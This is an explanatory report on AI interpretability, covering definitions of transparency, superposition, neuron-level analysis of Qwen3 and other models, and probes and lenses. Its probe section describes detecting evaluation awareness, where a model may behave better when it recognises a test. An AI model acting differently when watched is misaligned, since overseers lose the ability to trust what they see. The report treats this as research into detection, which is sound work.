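The four disagree more about what would make a system transparent. In a 2004 book, Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that speed is not the problem, since a modern computer does even a simple sum too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards. A long program could take more than a lifetime to check by hand, and even someone who finished checking it might not understand how the steps together produce the result.

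Creel makes a similar objection to simulatability. Following one input to one output shows only how the model handled that input. For example, tracing a path that leads straight to an error message does not make the whole program transparent. Even someone who traced every neuron in a network would not know why it gets the answer right, or how much each neuron contributed, so she concludes that the network lacks functional transparency.

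Researchers also disagree about whether a system that is transparent in one way must be transparent in the others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, treats Lipton's kinds of transparency as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Creel thinks each of her three kinds can occur without the others.

The two-neuron network from the start of this report is simulatable but not decomposable, which is a reason to keep the two properties separate. A reader can simulate it on paper in a minute, but neither its input of (3, 1) nor neuron A's activation of 2.5 has an intuitive explanation. A defender of the survey could answer that simulating a model includes being able to think about what it does, but then simulatability requires much more than arithmetic.

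"Algorithmic transparency" has also changed meaning. Lipton uses it to describe a property of the training method, and says deep learning lacks it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits its categories partly to Lipton but applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully examined. Qwen3-32B meets this definition because Qwen has published every step and every weight. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is algorithmically transparent.

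### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency, as Lipton and Creel use the word, means knowing how a system works. Interpretability is a looser term that usually refers to how easily people can make sense of a system. Lipton found no agreed definition, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls the concept ill-defined. An explanation is an account of an output given by a person or a program. It can be useful without making the system transparent, and it can be false.

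Creel discusses a program called LIME, which explains the decisions of other systems from the outside. Suppose a network diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME measures how the network's output varies for inputs close to this patient's and fits a simple weighted sum to the pattern. A doctor then sees a short list of factors, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue. The network did not produce this list, and may have used thousands of tiny factors. Creel counts this as partial functional transparency, because the list describes how the network behaves around this case.

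An explanation that is correct for one decision may be wrong for another. Suppose a system's output is x². A small increase in x raises the output by about six times that increase near x = 3, but lowers it by about the same amount near x = −3. The explanation "a higher x raises the output" would therefore be correct for the first decision and wrong for the second.

Lipton calls such explanations post-hoc and warns that people may optimize them, intentionally or not, to sound plausible, especially if the aim is to satisfy whoever asked.

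### Four hard cases

Suppose a lender uses a secret credit score with ten yes-or-no rules, each worth a fixed number of points. The score is a black box to applicants only because the lender withholds the rules. They would fit on an index card, and anyone who read them could apply them. Even without seeing the rules, an applicant who knew the ten questions and could submit made-up applications could work out all the point values in 11 attempts, using one application with every answer "no" and ten others that each changed a different answer to "yes". If the rules interacted in arbitrary ways, it could take all 2^10, or 1,024, combinations.

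People can learn something about how real scores work in a similar way. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, uses a simple statistical model that it chose partly for interpretability, according to Lipton. Borrowers have learned that they can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same as before.

Publishing the ten rules would not show whether they are fair. Creel describes risk scores based partly on a defendant's number of past arrests, which predict whether the defendant will reoffend. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the score is biased too, and nothing in the algorithm or the code shows it.

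Suppose a tax office publishes a program of 50 million lines. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, one programmer would need about 69 years to read it. This is almost entirely a "too large" problem, because a programmer can look up any single line and understand it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person can't work through even very simple rules mentally when there are enough of them. But a hundred programmers could divide the reading and finish in a little over eight months. None of them would know the whole program, and if it was full of kludges they might still struggle to say what it does overall, but each could explain their own part.

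The same division of labour fails for Qwen3-32B. Each of the hundred readers would get 328 million weights, and at the end none of them could say what their share was for. This is a bigger obstacle than the model's size, although the model is also too large to follow. Qwen has also withheld the text it trained the model on, which matters for some questions. Creel describes how Google researchers produced pictures of what an image network used to recognise a dumbbell, and found that the pictures included arms. They suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

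The last case is an experienced radiologist who glances at a scan, says that something is wrong and can't say how she knows. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. If a colleague presses the radiologist, she may point to a shadow on the scan, but the process that produced her judgment may differ from the one that produces her explanation. Lipton's example is admissions officers who credited their decisions to qualities such as leadership, when those explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

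The first claim doesn't fit the radiologist well, because nobody is withholding anything. She has no description of her own brain to hand over. "No access" would be a better name for the general problem. Secrecy is one cause of it, and the difficulty of recording from a living brain is another.

| Case, and for whom | Withheld | Too large to follow | Seen but not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ten-rule credit score, for an applicant | Yes | No | No |
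| Qwen3-32B, for someone who has downloaded it | Only the training text | Yes | Yes |
| Published 50-million-line program, for a programmer | No | Yes | Not line by line, but perhaps as a whole |
| Radiologist who can't say how she judges, for a colleague | Nobody is hiding it, but access is very limited | Yes | Yes, for the little that can be recorded |

Hospitals employ such people anyway, because they can check past diagnoses. A good record is evidence, but it has limits for models and perhaps for people. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

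### Is a downloadable model a black box?

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change everything inside them. Critics found this absurd because developers can have billions of unlabelled numbers without knowing what the numbers do.

Established usage supports both sides. In software testing, a white-box test is one in which the tester can see the code, even if the code is hard to follow. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used "white box" in 1961 for a system that someone has built to a known plan. Qwen3-32B is a white box in the testers' sense. At best, it partly meets Wiener's definition, because people planned its architecture but not its weights.

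*The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a hobbyist who studies the insides of language models, describes a disagreement that is mostly about what "black box" means. The physicist Barak Shoshany had told an audience that AI systems are black boxes because no one fully understands how they work. Henry, who gave a talk at the same event arguing that AI is not a black box, agrees that no one fully understands these systems but says that anyone with the weights can look inside. He compares them to a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, but Henry would not call the worm a black box.

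People also disagree about how long it will take to translate a model's computation into terms people can understand. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, Byrnes asks why a model that reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt did not write "banana", and thinks that a satisfying, intuitive answer might take decades of work. A commenter on the post expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions in less than ten years.

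The other disagreement is over whether people need to understand a network in order to control it. In the same comments, Belrose says that the essay's argument holds as long as developers use white-box optimization, which updates the network's internals directly. Gradient descent does this, and the person running it doesn't have to know what any weight is for. Full access is therefore valuable even to someone who can't interpret the weights, and an outside customer can neither see the weights nor update them this way.

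Being able to change a system is different from knowing how it works. Someone can adjust a sealed machine by turning its knobs without knowing what happens inside. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model to stop giving a false answer can check that the answer has changed. But unless they understand the network, they can't tell from the new weights whether they have corrected the cause of the error or only that one answer.

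Neither forecast about the apple question has been confirmed or refuted yet. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers studying these models' internal mechanisms have so far produced only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

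## Why a network's own numbers are hard to read

One reason these explanations are still partial is that the numbers inside a network aren't labelled with meanings. Layer 40 of Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 numbers for the word "France", and the 17th of them need not stand for anything. An engineer could replace all 5,120 with different numbers and adjust the weights to match, and the model would still give the same answer to every question.

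### Rotating the residual stream

In the small network with neurons A and B, the first token has the list (3, 1), which a reader can draw as an arrow that goes 3 to the right and 1 up. Rotating an arrow anticlockwise by about 53 degrees turns any (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3).

Suppose the engineer rotates the neurons' incoming weights in the same way. A's weights change from (0.5, 1) to (−0.5, 1), and B's change from (−1, 2) to (−2.2, 0.4). The neurons then compute:

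- Neuron A: −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 2.5
- Neuron B: −2.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = −1

These are the same results as before. A's outgoing weights become (0.44, −0.08), so A adds 2.5 × (0.44, −0.08) = (1.1, −0.2), and the token's vector becomes (2.1, 2.8). This is the original result, (3.5, 0), rotated by the same angle.

The rest of the network can be adjusted so that rotating a token's numbers doesn't change the output. Suppose the model's last matrix calculates the score for "Paris" by multiplying the token's two numbers by 1 and 0.5 and adding the products, which gives 3.5 in the original network. In the rotated network, the token's numbers are 2.1 and 2.8 and the weights are 0.2 and 1.1, so the score is 0.2 × 2.1 + 1.1 × 2.8, which is also 3.5.

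This works for any rotation, because multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a number that depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, and rotating both arrows together doesn't change these. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. If a layer multiplies the list x by a matrix M, the rotated layer multiplies Rx by MRᵀ and gets the same result, because MRᵀRx = Mx.

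For Qwen3-32B, the engineer would rotate the rows of the token table and every matrix that reads from the residual stream or adds to it. The rescaling before each step multiplies each of the 5,120 positions in the list by its own weight, so the engineer would first have to move those weights into the matrices that follow. The rescaling also divides the list by a number that depends only on its length as a vector, which rotation doesn't change. The two models would then give the same probabilities for every token, apart from rounding.

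The 17th number in the rotated model can be a mixture of all 5,120 numbers in the original, and no test of inputs and outputs could show which version came first. Training could still happen to give one position a meaning, but nothing in these steps requires it to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. It says these lists have no "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any set of directions.

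Rotating all the arrows together does not change the relations between them. In a well-known example, the arrow for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes close to the arrow for "queen", and this is still true after the rotation. Researchers who study the residual stream therefore look for directions that correspond to features, which are properties of the input or of the computation, such as being plural or mentioning a country.

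### Why neurons are different

The same trick fails for neurons. For the token (3, 1), neurons A and B compute sums of 2.5 and −1, then turn any negative sum into zero. Suppose an engineer rotates the two sums by 53 degrees before the zeroing, which gives (2.3, 1.4), and rotates them back afterwards. Both rotated numbers are positive, so zeroing doesn't change them, and rotating them back gives 2.5 and −1 again. B's activation should have been 0 but is now −1, so B adds −1 × (0.1, 0.3) to the stream, and the token leaves with (3.4, −0.3) instead of (3.5, 0).

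The rule applies to each neuron's number separately, so the engineer can reorder the neurons but can't generally mix them without changing what the network computes. Qwen3's smoother rule has the same effect. Neurons therefore do have a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for units of this kind. They add that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means but doesn't guarantee a simple answer.

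### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as legal Latin and soup recipes. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that such neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a network whose features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "France" with the activations (0.6, 0.8) and "football" with (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both subjects, so both are polysemantic. But the layer has only two features in two dimensions, and an observer can recover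 them exactly. Multiplying the first activation by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the products, gives 1 for France and 0 for football.

Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, for example in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

A network can fit more features than it has dimensions if it uses directions that are nearly, rather than exactly, at right angles to each other. Qwen3-32B's residual stream has room for only 5,120 directions that are all at exact right angles, but for many more that are close. Two directions chosen at random in a space of that size are typically within about a degree of a right angle. The inexact angles cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active as well.

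### Five features in two numbers

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, using a model small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n features. A matrix W compresses them into a shorter list, h = Wx, and the model then tries to reconstruct the input:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of constants called biases, one for each feature. In the training data, each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between input and output, with more weight on the more important features.

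In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave this model five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it stored more than two.

A regular pentagon is a natural way to fit in all five features. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, 72 degrees from its neighbours. Multiplying the matching coordinates of two arrows and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an arrow with itself, 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for arrows that aren't neighbours. In this example, every bias is −0.31.

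Suppose feature 1 is active with a strength of 1 and the others are 0. Adding the bias gives feature 1 a score of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, get 0.309 − 0.31, which is just below zero, and features 3 and 4 get −0.809 − 0.31 = −1.119. ReLU sets the negative scores to 0, so the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), which understates the strength of feature 1 but contains no false signals from the other features.

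Now suppose features 1 and 3, which aren't neighbours, are both active:

- Features 1 and 3 each get 1 − 0.809 − 0.31 = −0.119, so both vanish.
- Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.31 = 0.308.
- Features 4 and 5 each get 0.309 − 0.809 − 0.31 = −0.81, so they stay at zero.

The output is about (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which leaves out the two active features, 1 and 3, and shows only feature 2, which is inactive. This happens because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to (0.19, 0.59), exactly what the model would store if feature 2 were active alone with a strength of 0.62. Someone with full access to those two stored numbers couldn't tell the two cases apart either.

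The output is much more accurate when the two active features are neighbours. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each has an output of 1 + 0.309 − 0.31 = 0.999, and the other three stay at zero.

The table compares the pentagon with a model that stores two features perfectly and always returns 0 for the other three. It shows the total squared error, averaged over all combinations with the same number of active features, assuming every active feature has a strength of 1 and all five features are equally important.

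| Features active at once | Error with the pentagon | Error with only two features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The pentagon is better than storing only two features when at most two features are active and worse when more are, so its advantage depends on sparsity. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 2% of inputs. The pentagon's average error is then about 0.04, compared with 0.15 for storing two features. Language has many sparse features (most sentences don't mention France, for example), so a language model could also benefit from storing features this way.

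ReLU is essential to this result because it removes the small false signals. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without it, which never stored more features than it had dimensions. They warn that it's very unclear how far their findings apply to real networks.

The pentagon also shows how superposition differs from polysemantic neurons. The model applies no rule to the two numbers in h, so rotating the pentagon by any angle leaves every output unchanged. The five features are in superposition, but neither of the two numbers is a neuron in the strict sense.

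### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that examples like these convinced much of the field, including him, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily.

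Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the scorer couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

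If superposition is the cause, studying neurons one by one reveals little. A network could have packed its features together in many almost equally good ways, so the combination in any one neuron is largely arbitrary. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate the overlapping features.

### The 2026 challenge

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in his essay that he and others had misread this evidence. In Qwen3, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side is called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

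Cammarata explains most of the apparent exceptions with what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call this an arbitrary mixture, although each step makes sense. thezvi, a blogger who quotes the essay at length, includes another case: a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

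He now explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or a car seen from an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. These cases are useful evidence because a neuron that combined cats and cars at random would not be expected to respond to pool tables. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

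Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data but changing its architecture to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things.

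This is probably the essay's best evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, because the two theories predict different results here. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more things than an image classifier does.

Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a language model's neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would explain each computation with fewer parts.

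### Testing the descriptions

A person can invent a description for almost any set of examples, so a description should be judged by whether it predicts anything new. Goodfire published tests of this on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model, so its results don't directly check the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B.

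They first tested how many neurons the model needs at any one time. For each input, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. An error of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

An average increase of 0.058 per token is small, but it could come from large failures on a few tokens. Predictions could be slightly worse everywhere, or they could be unchanged on 99 tokens out of 100 and much worse on the other, with the probability of the correct token falling from 50% to about 0.15%.

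Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

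- **Detection:** a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation for each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Switching the neuron off damages the network's predictions, and the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
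- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. If a neuron responds only to French wine, the description "mentions of France" is wrong, but it would still separate the neuron's passages from random ones very well. It would have more trouble separating them from passages about French football. The synthesis test is more convincing, because text written from a badly mistaken description would be unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens of real text at activating the neuron. But passing shows only that the description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, which could have another role the description omits.

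In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so it always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. They translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

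One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, shows why it matters to look at a neuron's effect on the output as well as its inputs. It contributes the name "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see computer security and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, even though its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

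The 1% figure is therefore compatible with many older observations of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. It also measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, so neither can be used to confirm the other. But Shone and Dunlap, who don't work for Goodfire, reached a similar view of neurons with a different method.

### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him as if they have more than one meaning.

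Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activations and on what they regard as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers could count these as three meanings or, less strictly, as one meaning with offshoots. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise, and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

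His answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute. A clever enough observer may find a common theme in an arbitrary mixture, particularly after seeing it. One way to check is to apply the same procedure to random directions, each of which mixes many neurons. If the procedure finds tidy themes there too, the tidiness comes from the procedure. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of neurons' roles. The gap between those baselines and real neurons is better evidence on Nanda's objection than a high detection score.

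The most dramatic comparison, from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to 90% now, is misleading. As thezvi points out, the older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, while the newer one is for poles in a much larger model, with better tools and a different standard. A closer comparison is Cammarata's new estimate, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

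The weights of GPT-2 XL have not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from how people study and score its neurons. Better tools probably explain some of the rise and a looser standard may explain the rest, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed. A fair test would have the same judges apply the same standard to the old and new descriptions.

There is also some evidence that the result about weak activations doesn't fully carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose from about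 14,000 to about 286,000.

The same post questions whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Goodfire tested, are as selective as they look. A component called the router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so an expert's neurons can look selective partly because the router has already sorted the input. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a simple statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. The post doesn't report this check for Goodfire's model, and notes that that model's router depends much less on what the token is. The post also deserves the same caution as the essay, because it is the first from a pseudonymous group, which plans to test the 90% claim separately.

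Older image networks also provide some evidence against using neurons to explain a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's architecture, since he blames architecture for the problems in early image networks.

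Goodfire has a commercial interest in the findings because its business is interpreting neural networks. IBTimes UK reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. That interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and much of the work is on open models that outsiders can examine. But Goodfire's staff both set the standard for whether a neuron has a single meaning and judged how many neurons met it, so an independent labelling study would be more useful than another percentage from the company.

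### From neurons to reasoning

If the 90% estimate is correct, Qwen3-32B is more like the tax office's program, which is too large for one person to follow, than something people can see but not understand. A hundred readers could divide its 1,638,400 neurons into shares of 16,384, and each could say what most of the neurons in their share were for. With only the raw weights, they could not have explained any of them. Cammarata argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because explaining each neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

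This would still not tell readers how the model reasons. In inneratom-ai's tests, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 needed about 187,000 neurons per token. The seven-token question about France would therefore involve about 1.3 million activations, each with its own short description. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An inspector would therefore probably see many neurons for France, capitals and Paris, but a model that looks up the country's capital and one that merely completes a familiar phrase could both have such neurons. To tell which algorithm is running, the inspector would have to trace a circuit and change parts of it to find out how the neurons affect one another.

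Neuron labels also leave out attention. If an attention head copies information about France to the question mark's position, a neuron there may respond to it, but the neuron's label doesn't show which token the information came from.

Superposition may also occur between the layers. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, which all add their results to the residual stream's lists of 5,120 numbers. If most of those neurons contribute distinct features, their directions have to overlap, because only 5,120 directions can be at right angles. So Cammarata could be right that neurons rarely mix unrelated things while the residual stream still holds more features than it has dimensions. Interference between those features could matter even if every neuron had a perfect label.

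Nanda also objects that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, Hindustan Times reports. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects helps form a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Such combinations are hard to check for because 187,000 neurons form about 17 billion possible pairs, before counting larger groups. In Qwen3-32B, the 2–4% of poles that nobody yet understands would number between about 65,000 and 131,000. Nobody can rule out that these do something important, and proving that an inspection missed nothing is much harder than explaining what it found.

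Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for several safety tasks based on what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Increasing or decreasing the neurons' effect changed a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

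## Tools that translate internal states into concepts

Besides labelling neurons, researchers attach words to a model's numbers using linear probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. These tools usually start from the residual stream, where a feature can be a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

All of these tools work at the level of the network, on activations that an engineer copies with a hook. For the word "France" in layer 40 of Qwen3-32B, the copy is a list of 5,120 numbers, written as h in the formulas below. Getting h requires white-box access. Customers who can only send questions and read answers don't have it, so outsiders generally can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on its Claude models. They can try the methods on open models. For example, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small experiment with one of the lenses.

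The list h contains no words, so each tool must get them from elsewhere. A probe uses labels that people give to examples, and a lens uses the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns, which someone then describes. A natural language autoencoder uses a second language model to write the description. Many of the tools' typical errors can be traced to the source of the words.

### Linear probes

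A linear probe checks an activation for one property, such as whether the text is in French. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, then choose a list of weights w and a constant b. The probe's score is

score = w · h + b

where w · h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. A positive score counts as a yes.

One way to choose w is to take the average activation of the examples with the property and subtract the average of those without it. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for French text and (2, 2) for English. Then w = (2, −1), and b = −4.5 puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. A new token with the list (3.5, 1) gets 2 × 3.5 − 1 × 1 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as French.

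Researchers can also fit w and b by gradient descent, which picks up subtler patterns but is also more likely to pick up coincidences in the examples. With 5,120 weights and a constant, a probe can almost always separate 5,121 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore have to test a probe on examples it wasn't fitted to.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a probe for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic generated some prompts that explicitly described a situation as a test and others that described the same situation without calling it a test. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of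 prompts is the vector w.

The probe was somewhat noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with those of a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. In one of these, the model played a shopping assistant for a darknet market, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the transcript's probe score was among the top 5%.

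Some of the noise may come from the labels. All the positive examples mentioned a test, so the probe may partly detect testing as a topic, which also comes up when a programmer asks for help checking code.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the second number in a token's list is 5 for French text and 0 for English. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −2.5 would identify the language every time. But if every later weight that multiplies the second number is 0, the number has no effect on the output. To find out whether the number matters, a researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes.

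### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A lens ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation favours them, so nobody has to choose a property in advance. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes h from a middle layer and skips straight to the model's last steps:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the usual rescaling, and W_U is the final matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The method works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the words it produces often make no sense, because the remaining layers have yet to change what the numbers represent.

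Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

J-lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J h)), where J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The expression ∂h_final / ∂h is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that shows how much each number in the final list changes when a number in h changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on both the current token and later ones. Averaging keeps an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to write and removes much of what is specific to one context. For a model of Qwen3-32B's size, J would have about 26 million numbers per layer.

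A reader can compute J by hand for the small network with neurons A and B, using its two tokens as the prompts. For the token (3, 1), raising the first number by 0.1 raises A's activation by 0.05 and changes the layer's output by (0.11, −0.02). Raising the second number by 0.1 changes the output by (0.02, 0.06). For the token (1, 2), where B is active too, the changes are (0.10, −0.05) and (0.04, 0.12). Dividing these changes by 0.1 and averaging over the two tokens gives J, which turns any (x, y) into (1.05x + 0.3y, −0.35x + 0.9y).

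The table compares the lenses' scores for "Paris", before softmax and without rescaling, using final weights of 1 and 0.5.

| Token | Logit lens | J-lens | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.50 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| (1, 2) | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.75 |

For (1, 2), the J-lens is closer to the actual score than the logit lens. For (3, 1), the logit lens happens to be exactly right because the layer's two changes cancel out. The J-lens is slightly off because it uses an average Jacobian instead of this token's own.

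The J-lens can detect reasoning steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers. When they replaced the part of the activation that represented "spider" with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar replacements produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

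The same method provides some evidence about how a model knows the capital of France. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model made it give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. This would be surprising if the model had only memorized the phrase "capital of France". However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

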